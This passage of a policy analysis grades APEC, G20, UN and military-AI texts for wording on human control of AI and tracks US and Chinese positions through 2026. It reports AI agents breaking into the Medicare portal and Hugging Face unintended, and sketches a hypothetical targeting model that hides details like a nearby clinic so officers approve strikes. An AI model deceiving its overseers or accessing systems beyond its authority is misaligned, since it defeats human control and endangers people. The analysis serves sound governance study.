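China hosted the APEC leaders in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November 2026. It wanted them to agree on a "Shenzhen declaration" with practical results on AI and other subjects, according to EconoTimes' *China Seeks APEC Leaders' Deal on Shenzhen Declaration Next Week* (2026). It also proposed a separate statement on AI. APEC's account of the officials' talks, reported in EconoTimes' *China's APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026), described a text that would encourage the use of AI in health care, education and energy, call for safe and trusted development, and address digital divides.

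On 17 November Chen Xu, the Chinese chair of the senior officials' meeting, said that members had reached an "important consensus" on AI and had discussed its safe deployment and responsible application, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). Two days later the leaders adopted an "Outlook" that barely mentions AI by name.

In paragraph 13, the leaders use the phrase "digital and emerging technologies" seven times, counting the title of another document. The Outlook's passages on technology mention AI only in the name of the 2025 Initiative, but the phrase mostly means AI. The leaders later support reliable and affordable energy for developing these technologies, which makes most sense for the data centres that run AI.

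The wording on risk is in paragraph 12, where the leaders encourage governments to deal with risks "such as" data breaches, online scams and the "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies". The text is grade 2, higher than the Gyeongju texts, although it does not use the word AI and they used it often. Chinese drafting or a year of incidents may explain the improvement, but the sentence is too general to show which.

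The word "deliberate" excludes control risk from the last item, because nobody intended the Medicare or Hugging Face break-ins. "Data breaches" is broader. The Medicare break-in was a data breach in the ordinary sense, and the leaders do not say that a person must cause one. The sentence therefore covers some of the damage that an uncontrolled agent could do, but not the loss of control itself.

The rest of the Outlook covers subjects such as jobs, energy, farming, forests and corruption, and adds nothing on control. The leaders support "human-centric innovation" and "responsible approaches". In the Chinese version, "human-centric" becomes *yi renmin wei zhongxin*, "centred on the people", a standard Communist Party slogan about whom policy should serve. The English term might suggest that people stay in charge of machines, but that meaning is harder to find in the Chinese.

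### What happened to the word AI

The leaders adopted a second text in Shenzhen, the *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (APEC, 2026; reported by Xinhua, 2026), which probably grew out of China's AI proposal. Like the proposal, it supports wider digital access and the use of digital and emerging technologies in health care, education and energy. But its main subject is now employment, and it omits the proposal's call for safe and trusted development. It mentions no risk from technology and would get grade 0 by itself.

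Several of its phrases come from the AI Initiative of 2025, with a different noun.

| AI Initiative, 2025 | Technology statement, 2026 |
|---|---|
| "the strategic potential of AI" | "the potential of the digital economy and digital and emerging technologies" |
| "Building AI Capacities at All Levels" | "building digital and emerging technologies capabilities at all levels" |
| "navigate the AI transition" | "navigating the digital and emerging technologies transition" |
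| "foundational AI knowledge" | "foundational digital and emerging technologies knowledge" |

The replacements are clumsy, and hardly anyone would write "foundational digital and emerging technologies knowledge" from scratch. The drafters seem to have started with sentences about AI and changed the term. The comparison shows only the beginning and end of the process, so they could have made the change in an early draft or at the last minute.

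The official Chinese version of the Outlook warns of the deliberate misuse of AI in a sentence where the English does not name AI. The English has "digital and emerging technologies", while 中国网's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026) has *rengong zhineng he qita xinxing jishu*, "artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies". Everywhere else the Chinese follows the English and avoids AI except in proper names, as does the Chinese text of the technology statement, 新华网's *聚焦APEC丨亚太经合组织关于亚太地区新兴技术促进就业和繁荣的声明* (2026). The translators may have worked from an earlier draft and missed one sentence, or Chinese officials may have kept the word there on purpose.

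No delegation has said publicly who asked for the change. Carlos Kuriyama, director of APEC's policy support unit, said on 17 November that the American delegation was working with the others on shared wording and that the text was not final, according to EconoTimes' *APEC Delegates Press for Summit Statement Amid U.S.-China Trade Strains* (2026). He did not mention a dispute over the term.

The timing suggests that the United States and China settled on "digital and emerging technologies" in November because the phrase let each avoid the other's term in a shared text. On 2 September the United States chaired a meeting in Chapel Hill whose main statement uses the word "AI" throughout, so American officials had no objection to it then. Late that month, according to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed to use "super intelligence" instead. American agencies have adopted the new term, and the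 U.S. Department of Commerce website now lists "Super Intelligence" among its issues. Chinese documents still use "AI".

Some of the Outlook's wording also resembles the American texts. The leaders encourage exchanges of good practice "to support the growth of local innovation ecosystems", a phrase that appears verbatim in the Carolina Principles. Both texts also contain "prosperity and opportunity for all our peoples", whereas the Gyeongju leaders had written "all our people". These similarities are only weak evidence of American involvement in the drafting, since China had also accepted the Carolina Principles and could have borrowed from them to please Washington.

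The leaders therefore most likely compromised over names, with the United States unwilling to write "artificial intelligence" and China unwilling to write "super intelligence". China may have suggested the neutral phrase, since it was the host and wanted an agreed text. But a dispute over names cannot explain why "safe and trusted development" disappeared, because the leaders could have asked for safe and trusted emerging technologies. That omission looks more like the wording choice at Chapel Hill, where the ministers also preferred "secure" to "safe".

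The loss of "safe" may matter less in Beijing than the English text suggests, because Chinese has one ordinary word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The Chinese version of the Outlook uses it for food safety, food security and the "secure" innovation ecosystem that the leaders want. Chinese officials can accept "secure" in the English text and publish a Chinese version that also seems to be about safety.

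The neutral term "emerging technologies" is a bigger problem for a warning about control risk than for one about misuse. People can misuse any technology, so the warning in paragraph 12 makes sense without naming AI. A warning that "emerging technologies" might act against human intent would make little sense, because the phrase also covers drones and new materials. Two governments that cannot agree on a name for AI can still agree that criminals may abuse it, but they would need to name or at least describe it to say that it might escape control.

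### The record by date

The table lists the main texts on AI from the two forums, including the 2026 ministerial texts that prepare for the Miami summit. Each government joined by consensus unless the table shows otherwise.

| Text | Date | US | China | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 AI Principles, Osaka | June 2019 | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| G20 New Delhi Declaration | September 2023 | Yes | Yes | 3 |
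| G20 Rio de Janeiro Declaration | November 2024 | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| APEC Gyeongju Declaration and AI Initiative | November 2025 | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| G20 Johannesburg Declaration | November 2025 | No, boycott | Yes | Not a shared text |
| G20 finance chair's statement, Asheville | September 2026 | Yes | Except four paragraphs, none on AI | 2 |
| G20 innovation statement and Carolina Principles, Chapel Hill | September 2026 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
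| APEC Shenzhen Outlook and technology statement | November 2026 | Yes | Yes | 2 |

None of the shared texts reaches grade 4, which is unsurprising for forums that exist to promote trade and growth. In 2023 the two governments accepted grade 3 wording at the G20 summit in New Delhi and, less than two months later, grade 4 wording in the Bletchley Declaration.

A bilateral acknowledgment could reuse the human oversight clause from the older G20 texts, which both governments accepted three times, though always under earlier American policy on AI (the first Trump administration in 2019 and the Biden administration after that). It could also reuse the warning about misuse from the 2026 texts, which the current administration has accepted. A negotiator who wanted to go further could try to add unintended behaviour to the list of risks in the Shenzhen sentence. The wording would allow this because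 the leaders introduced their list with "such as", but the other side would notice at once that the addition changed the subject from how people use AI to how AI itself behaves.

### The Miami summit

The G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, and as of early December their officials were still negotiating the declaration. In November, Alexander Pankin, a Russian deputy foreign minister, described the draft as substantial and built around key economic problems, according to *МИД России сообщил о подготовке итогового документа саммита G20 в США* (Карпенко, 2026). *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (РИА Новости, 2026) reports that the Russian foreign ministry said on 4 December that members disagreed over some sections.

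Trade seems to be the main obstacle. Базанов and Костина (2026) report in *Заключить контакт*, an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, that the United States wants to rewrite world trade rules in a way that would legitimise its tariffs, and that other members object. These accounts of the dispute do not mention AI. If the draft has a paragraph on AI, officials have probably settled the wording already or kept it too mild to argue about. Either would be consistent with reusing the statement ministers agreed in Chapel Hill, which the Chinese report on that meeting describes as preparation for the leaders' summit.

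The two governments may differ over what to call the technology. The cover of Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a collection of articles by leaders attending the summit, refers to support for "super intelligence and digital innovation". Xi's article in the collection is titled "We need just, equitable artificial intelligence governance". The leaders could repeat the phrase from Shenzhen, or one government could accept the other's term.

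Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, put artificial intelligence first in the title of his article on that year's agenda. British officials wrote the Bletchley draft, so they have experience getting the United States and China to accept a sentence on control. However, a country that disliked the text at Bletchley and later AI summits could decline to sign it, as China did in Seoul and the United States did in Paris, whereas a G20 member can stay in and have a sentence it dislikes removed.

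## Texts on human control of military AI

Most official wording on AI and human control concerns weapons. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Its 128 parties, including the United States and China, decide by consensus. Since 2014 they have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention.

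Diplomats in this field argue over three terms. Human responsibility means that a person answers for what a weapon does. A government can arrange this even for a weapon that nobody can call back. Human judgment means that a person has weighed the decision, perhaps hours before the weapon acts. Human control is usually the most demanding term and the closest to control risk, because it suggests that someone can still direct or stop the weapon. But all three terms describe safeguards, so they are grade 3.

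### The eleven principles of 2019

In November 2019 the CCW parties endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons by consensus, after what the Arms Control Association calls considerable debate. Government experts had provisionally agreed ten of them in 2018 and added the last, on "human–machine interaction", in 2019, according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. The central principle is that human responsibility for decisions on using weapons "must be retained since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The text gets grade 3 because it refers to responsibility.

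The experts left out "human control" deliberately. Most states used the term, but the American delegation argued that "human judgement" was more meaningful, and critics of "control" pointed out that people could read it in contradictory ways. The group removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its 2019 report at American insistence. The principles do mention a "responsible chain of human command and control", but that is a military expression for who gives orders to whom.

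Two of the other principles would make it harder to extend the text to control risk. The first is that policy measures should not anthropomorphise the technology. The experts presumably wanted to stop people from holding a weapon responsible, but a negotiator could also use the principle against a sentence like the one in the Bletchley draft, in which AI systems "may seek" influence. The second is that work under the convention should not "hamper progress in or access to peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technologies", and those uses include most of what frontier AI companies do.

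India came closest to raising control risk in the 2019 talks. It suggested that a key characteristic of autonomous weapons should be the ability to learn by themselves or to redefine a mission or objective independently. A warning about weapons redefining their missions would have been grade 4. Costa Rica and Peru, among others, found India's description too restrictive, presumably because it would have excluded simpler autonomous weapons from the discussion. States that want broad rules thus have a reason to keep control risk out of the definition, because they are also concerned about weapons that work as designed.

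### The summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. It ended with a call to action that covers all military uses of AI, including software that advises commanders. GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) counts 57 states that agreed to the call, including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* puts the number above 60 and names the United States and China as signatories.

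In the published call, REAIM (2023), the governments commit to work to ensure that "humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when using military AI. They also want human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". That caveat is an unusually frank admission, for a diplomatic text, that a person nominally overseeing a system may be too slow or too busy to do it. The call refers to responsibility and oversight but does not use the phrase "human control", and it gets grade 3.

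Some of the reasoning in this text resembles the paragraph on frontier AI that governments agreed at Bletchley nine months later. The governments that joined the earlier text recognise risks "many of which we cannot foresee to date" and mention unreliable systems, unintended consequences and unintended escalation. "Unintended consequences" could be read to include control risk, but the phrase also covers the effects of a targeting program that works as instructed, for instance if it speeds up a crisis.

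Neither government treated the call as its preferred approach. The United States brought its own framework to the summit. *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (Sterling, 2023) reports that China's representative, Jian Tan, said countries should work through the UN and "oppose seeking absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI". His statement was consistent with a 2021 Chinese position paper, which listed the risks of military AI as miscalculation, lost trust and escalation, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). These risks arise between states and would exist even if every AI system operated as instructed.

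At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries including the United States backed a "blueprint for action". China sent a representative but was one of about 30 countries that did not support the text, according to Forces News' *China opts out as 60 countries agree on the responsible military use*. *International Guidelines for Military AI* describes the blueprint as stressing the need for human control, which is also grade 3. If that summary matches the wording, the United States accepted a term it had struck out in Geneva five years earlier. The term was probably not the reason China withheld support either, because in November 2024 it and the United States affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

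Neither the United States nor China signed the declaration from the third summit, in February 2026, so it commits neither of them. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that 35 of the 85 participating countries signed. It also relays an article in Beijing Daily, a Chinese newspaper, whose author thought the United States feared that international rules would slow its technology and limit its deployment. The same fear would explain China's refusal just as well.

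### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly's resolutions on civilian AI exclude military uses, which the Assembly has addressed in separate resolutions and put to a vote. The United States voted in 2024 for the first resolution on AI in the military domain, 79/239, but in 2025 it voted against a similar one, 80/58 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The Assembly adopted the second on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. China was not among the ten states that opposed it or abstained (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*), so it either voted in favour or did not vote. China probably supported the 2024 text.

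In the 2025 resolution, the Assembly mainly urges states to address the "opportunities and challenges" of military AI and arranges a meeting to discuss them. That request is grade 1 and does not mention human responsibility, judgment or control, so the American vote against the resolution was hardly a vote against human control. In its explanation, the United States objected to "centralized control over a critical technology and the United States of America's warfighters", by which it meant UN control over AI. It also said that it welcomed talks with other nations on the subject outside the UN, but three months later it did not sign at the REAIM summit, which is outside the UN.

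*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the meeting took place in Geneva in June 2026 and that the United States did not attend. Many participants worried that AI speeds up decisions in combat, leaving less time for informed human judgment. They also mentioned errors and malfunctions. These problems are serious, but none of them involves a system with aims that conflict with its users'.

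On the same day in December 2025, the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States voted against and China abstained. The Assembly refers in the resolution to the "challenges and concerns" these weapons raise (grade 1) and calls on the CCW parties to finish their work on a possible instrument.

A third resolution that day, 80/23, deals with AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) "demands" that states maintain "human control and oversight" over these systems. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions, and the United States voted against. China abstained and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*.

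The preamble of this resolution comes closer to control risk than the other Assembly texts on military AI. The Assembly worries that AI-driven decision-making "could reduce human control and oversight". The Bletchley text also describes AI reducing human control, but there AI systems "may seek" to do it. In the nuclear resolution, distorted information and shorter time to react reduce control, and a separate paragraph lists malfunctions, intrusion and misleading outputs. People lose control here because they have delegated too much to a system that acts too quickly or makes mistakes. The resolution gets grade 3.

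In the same preamble, the Assembly takes note of the affirmation by China and the United States in November 2024, but neither government voted for the resolution. Their affirmation covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution covers entire command systems, and it contains repeated references to the total elimination of nuclear weapons and a request that nuclear-armed states publish their doctrines. Any of these differences could be a reason to refuse the text while keeping to the narrower principle. The American explanation quoted above dealt with the broader resolution on military AI, so the reason for the vote on this one is a guess.

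### The experts' report of September 2026

On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the CCW's expert group adopted a report, again by consensus, setting out elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, says in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that it includes a requirement of "control and human judgment", so that the use of these weapons complies with the law of armed conflict, and describes how people exercise both. The experts apparently settled the argument of 2019 by using the majority's term and the American one together.

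This is grade 3 wording, and it matters because the Trump administration joined the consensus. The United States also did more than stay silent. The Washington Post, citing documents and three people with knowledge of the talks, reported that American and Russian diplomats rewrote much of the text on the last day, in a closed meeting with the UN's cameras off. According to Xinhua's account of that report, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), each country had brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The deleted passages included requirements that people review targets selected by AI before a strike, that systems work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, and that users take ethics into account.

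Austria's delegate supported the substance of this account a few days later, without naming anyone. He regretted that "a few delegations" had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. China's delegate welcomed the report in a short statement and did not mention the deletions. Xinhua publicised them, but this is weak evidence that Beijing wanted the stronger text, because the story embarrassed Washington whichever text Beijing preferred.

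For control risk, the loss of "predictable" and "reliable" matters more than the loss of target review, because those words describe the machine rather than a task for a person. A weapon that pursued an aim nobody gave it would fail the requirement to be predictable. The report did keep something similar. In den Bosch mentioned a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of a weapon in different circumstances.

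In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The 2023 version contained provisions similar to some of those deleted in Geneva, and American negotiators may have wanted to avoid agreeing abroad to rules that their government was about to drop. The new directive had not appeared by late September.

The CCW parties decided what to do with the experts' work at their review conference in November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a night of concessions in which the parties moved from a binding protocol to an "instrument" of unspecified legal force. Around 2 a.m. on 21 November, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed. According to *UN arms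 conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026), the expert group has until the end of 2028 to write the text, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding.

The argument in November was about legal force, and the principle of human control was largely undisputed. Even Russia's delegate had said in September that human control over these weapons was an important element, provided each state could choose its own methods. A government that defines human control for itself can accept the principle without changing any of its weapons.

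The table lists the texts that at least one of the two governments joined, or on which they voted.

| Text | Date | US | China | Main term | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW guiding principles | November 2019 | Consensus | Consensus | Responsibility | 3 |
| REAIM call to action | February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Responsibility, oversight | 3 |
| REAIM blueprint | September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Control | 3 |
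| Resolution 79/239, military AI | December 2024 | For | Probably for | None in its main request | At least 1 |
| Resolution 80/58, military AI | December 2025 | Against | Neither against nor abstaining | None in its main request | At least 1 |
| Resolution on autonomous weapons | December 2025 | Against | Abstained | None in the UN's summary | At least 1 |
| Resolution 80/23, nuclear command | December 2025 | Against | Abstained | Control and oversight | 3 |
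| CCW experts' report | September 2026 | Consensus | Consensus | Control and judgment | 3 |

### Delegation and disobedience

These texts limit what people may delegate to a machine, whereas control risk is the risk that a machine departs from its instructions. The deleted clause on target review is a good test of whether promising to limit delegation implies recognizing control risk.

Even if both governments had promised that a person would review every target an AI system selects, the system could still mislead the reviewer. The Maven Smart System helped American forces identify targets in Iran in early 2026, according to Klare. A later system could be built on a frontier model trained partly on how often officers approve its proposals. The model could learn to leave out of its summaries the details that make officers hesitate, such as a clinic next to the target. An officer reviewing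 the summary would then see nothing wrong and approve the strike.

The army has done exactly what it promised, but the model is steering the army's decisions in a way nobody intended, so the promise does not protect against control risk. Making the promise also does not show that a government has considered such a model, since legal liability and ordinary software errors are reason enough to want a person to review targets.

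Insisting on human review suggests that a government expects the machine to make some errors. Review works against errors that the reviewer can see, but it works badly against a system that influences what the reviewer sees. A government worried about such a system would also ask for tests of how the model behaves when it has reason to think nobody is checking, or for officers to have access to the original images.

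A government could also take control risk very seriously without requiring human control of every weapon. It could keep frontier models out of its armed forces altogether and still let a simple, well-tested air defence system fire by itself.

In practice, however, a government that promises to keep human control over a weapon has to make sure that the software cannot get around the person in charge. If the weapon runs on a frontier model, officials will have to consider control risk to keep the promise, even if they did not have that risk in mind when they made it. But the obligation covers only military systems, so it would not have applied to the agents that broke into the Medicare portal and Hugging Face.

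## How the commitments fared after the US policy change of 2025

Most of the shared texts with wording on control date from before Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. None of them is binding, so no court can rule that a government has broken one, and a commitment in them can lapse without any announcement. A government can renounce a text, for instance by asking the host to remove its name from the list, or stay on the list but adopt policies that contradict the text. It can also fail to pay for work it promised, or its officials can stop mentioning the text even when it is relevant.

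Only renunciation settles the matter. A policy may contradict half a sentence and support the rest, and silence may mean only that nobody asked.

The Bletchley phrase on "unintended issues of control" is hard to test because the governments stated only that a risk may exist and promised nothing. A government would contradict that statement by acting as though the risk did not exist, for example by examining frontier models for every danger except this one. Elsewhere in the Declaration, the governments resolved to support research on frontier safety, which a government could fail to fund.

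### What Washington withdrew in 2025

On his first day in office Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's main order on AI. Biden had signed it on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, and it required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked it along with orders on many other subjects, and its opening reasons include border policy and "climate extremism". Two months later Trump reported the revocation to the Speaker of the House in a letter printed as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The letter identified the order by number and date and cited two laws on emergency powers.

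The administration has therefore shown that it can formally withdraw a text when it wants to. This withdrawal did not affect the Bletchley Declaration, which could not have been on the list because it is not an executive action. But it removed the domestic rule that had given the Declaration's passage on safety testing some force in the United States.

Vice President Vance came closer to disowning the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On 11 February 2025 he told the Paris summit that his subject was AI opportunity, and that safety had been "the title of the conference a couple of years ago", as Nover (2025) reports in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*. He also said that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*. The Daily Signal (2025), a conservative outlet that liked the speech, quotes his qualification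 that he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window". In these remarks Vance dismissed safety as a conference theme, but he did not deny that an AI system might act against human intent.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute, which Gina Raimondo had announced at Bletchley, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI is to run voluntary evaluations with AI companies, focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The remit covers covert behaviour by AI systems only in connection with systems built by adversaries, and the main example is a backdoor. This is closer to misuse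 than to control risk, because people plant backdoors.

The word "demonstrable" in CAISI's remit probably kept control risk off the list of risks in 2025, when a sceptical official could still dismiss it as theoretical. That would be harder after the break-ins of 2026. CAISI could now take up control risk without a change to its remit, because the words "such as" leave the list open.

### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

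The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) includes a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies. It lists the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the G20, but not the AI summits, among the organisations that have proposed frameworks for AI. The White House objects that too many of these efforts have promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct, or have come under the influence of Chinese companies. It wants American diplomats to stay in these bodies and "vigorously advocate" for innovation and American values, which is roughly what they did at the G20 meeting in Chapel Hill a year later.

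None of these complaints applies very well to the Bletchley phrase. It does not regulate anything or set a code of conduct. British officials wrote the first draft, regardless of who later softened it.

Eleven pages earlier in the same plan, the White House writes that the inner workings of frontier AI systems are "poorly understood" and that this can make it "hard to predict the behavior of any specific AI system". In the Declaration, the governments at Bletchley had given almost the same reason for their concern, writing that the capabilities of these models were "not fully understood" and so "hard to predict". The Trump administration therefore accepted the premise of the Bletchley sentence on control, twenty months after its predecessor had done so, though the wording may not come from the Declaration, since AI researchers often make this point.

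The Bletchley Declaration gave poor understanding of AI as a reason to expect substantial risks. The plan instead presents it as a limit on how much the United States can get out of its AI, because unpredictable systems are "challenging to use" in defence and other fields where lives are at stake.

The plan again proposes research as the remedy. It gives the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, the lead in a programme on interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), robustness against attack, and "AI control systems". Among specialists, AI control usually means measures that keep a system from doing harm even if it is trying to get around them. The White House does not define the term, so an official could also take it to mean ordinary steering of a machine. The passage is evidence of what the administration wanted to study, but it doesn't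 show how much was spent, because it assigns the work to agencies without giving a budget and a recommendation in a plan does not appropriate money.

Later in the plan, the White House asks CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Its main examples, such as cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, are mostly forms of misuse and do not include unpredictable behaviour. The administration was concerned about unpredictable behaviour mainly because it would make models less useful.

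### Kratsios at the UN and in New Delhi

On 24 September 2025 the UN Security Council held a debate on AI. Yoshua Bengio opened the expert briefings and described three risks, the last of which was misalignment, including its extreme form, the loss of human control. His briefing gave both the American and Chinese representatives a clear opportunity to address control risk.

Michael Kratsios mainly used his speech to reject what he called "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies (Axios, 2025). He also listed "so-called existential risk" with social equity and "climate catastrophism" as ideological fixations that endanger progress, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). CSIS interprets this as scepticism about any large-scale risk from AI that would justify international rules.

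Kratsios's reply to Bengio is the strongest evidence that the administration had turned against the idea behind the Bletchley phrase, though it is not a renunciation. The governments at Bletchley did not mention extinction, and someone can dismiss talk of extinction and still accept that AI agents sometimes do things nobody wanted. But Bengio had just described the risk as a matter of degree, and Kratsios answered only the most extreme version. He then called AI "an extension of human ingenuity and capacities". If AI is only that, it is hard to see how it could work against people. The danger he did acknowledge was the "improper use of AI systems", which could weaken deterrence or strengthen political control.

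In New Delhi the following February, Kratsios recalled that governments had moved over the series of summits from discussing AI safety to AI action and then AI impact (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He called this "clearly a positive development" but suspected it was mostly cosmetic. He argued that policies focused on "safety and speculative risks" protect established companies from competition and keep developing countries out of the AI economy. The point about competition is serious, since large companies can afford safety rules that small ones cannot, but the cost of rules has no bearing on whether the risk is real.

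He also advised governments against joining international efforts that are "purely symbolic" or that sacrifice national self-determination. The United States still endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which imposes no obligations.

### The partial turn of 2026

Less than three months after that speech, the administration became more closely involved in frontier AI. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A commentary in Lawfare described the new approach as dominating AI "by understanding it", but added that the administration was signalling it inconsistently. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it because he did not like "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*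 (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders.

On 2 June Trump signed a narrower version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Agencies develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". That release can come earlier than the public one, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. The arrangement is voluntary, and Trump states that nothing in that section of the order authorises a licensing requirement.

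The order does not mention loss of control. In the closest passage, Trump tells the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data or information" for a criminal purpose. In the same month, an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal, although nobody was using it for that purpose. The passage is grade 2 wording and does not cover such a case.

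Accounts differ on how much of Biden's policy the order restored. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, says the new approach closely matches the structure of the mandatory one that Trump had revoked. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied in a social media post that it was overseeing AI models, saying that such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. Three days after signing the order, Trump also rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and replaced it with one directing the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026).

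The government's next steps cast doubt on the term "voluntary". On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline worldwide, and the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 system to vetted partners. Five Democratic senators complained of an "unpredictable approach", Fortune (2026) reports. These measures were far more forceful than anything the governments had encouraged at Bletchley. But a government can restrict a model because criminals or rivals might use it, so the measures do not show that officials were worried about what the model might do by itself.

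OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in that July was a better test. A White House official said that Kratsios had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to a news report posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, responded by proposing an "AI Kill Switch Act". The bill, which is plainly grade 4, would let the Department of Homeland Security step in during a "loss-of-control scenario", in which an AI model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. It is only a bill, and two members of Congress cannot speak for the United States abroad, but it shows that politicians of both parties were willing to publicly support the idea.

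Trump continued to resist curbs on AI. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, written on the eve of Xi Jinping's visit in September, describes Trump's messages on safety as mixed. Trump had posted that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and had presented his own leadership and regulatory powers as enough protection from AI's dangers, which acknowledged that those dangers exist. On the day of the summit, he wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

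### Beijing's record

China is a useful comparison because its government did not change. Xi Jinping was in power when Wu Zhaohui attended the Bletchley summit, and still is.

At the Security Council debate of September 2025, Vice Minister Ma Zhaoxu spoke just before Kratsios. According to the United Nations transcript, he asked governments to "ensure that AI remains under human control" and, in the same sentence, to prevent lethal weapons that operate without human intervention. Wu had said nearly the same at Bletchley, and a year after Ma's speech Xi called in Washington for the development of AI to be "always under human control". The Chinese position has therefore been very stable, but it has stayed at grade 3. Ma also warned that the malicious use and misuse of military AI could lead to disasters. Like Kratsios, he did not take up Bengio's point about systems that depart from human intent,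 and by linking human control to weapons he made his sentence easy to read as being about delegation.

Ma also cited three Chinese initiatives on AI governance: the General Assembly resolution on capacity-building, a global action plan and a proposed organisation for AI cooperation. He welcomed the UN's new scientific panel and dialogue but did not mention the Bletchley Declaration.

China published its action plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, the same month as the American one. It opens by describing AI as "an international public good", in the translation published by Xinhua as *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). On safety, according to Just Security, the Chinese government wants states and standards bodies to agree on a "widely recognized safety governance framework". That phrase describes how authorities should manage AI and does not mention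 loss of control. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the plan also refers explicitly to the Global Digital Compact and calls the UN the "main channel" for global governance. The Compact promises "robust human oversight", so China has kept at least one shared text with control wording in circulation. Its reason is more likely to be the Compact's support for a UN role than the half-sentence on oversight.

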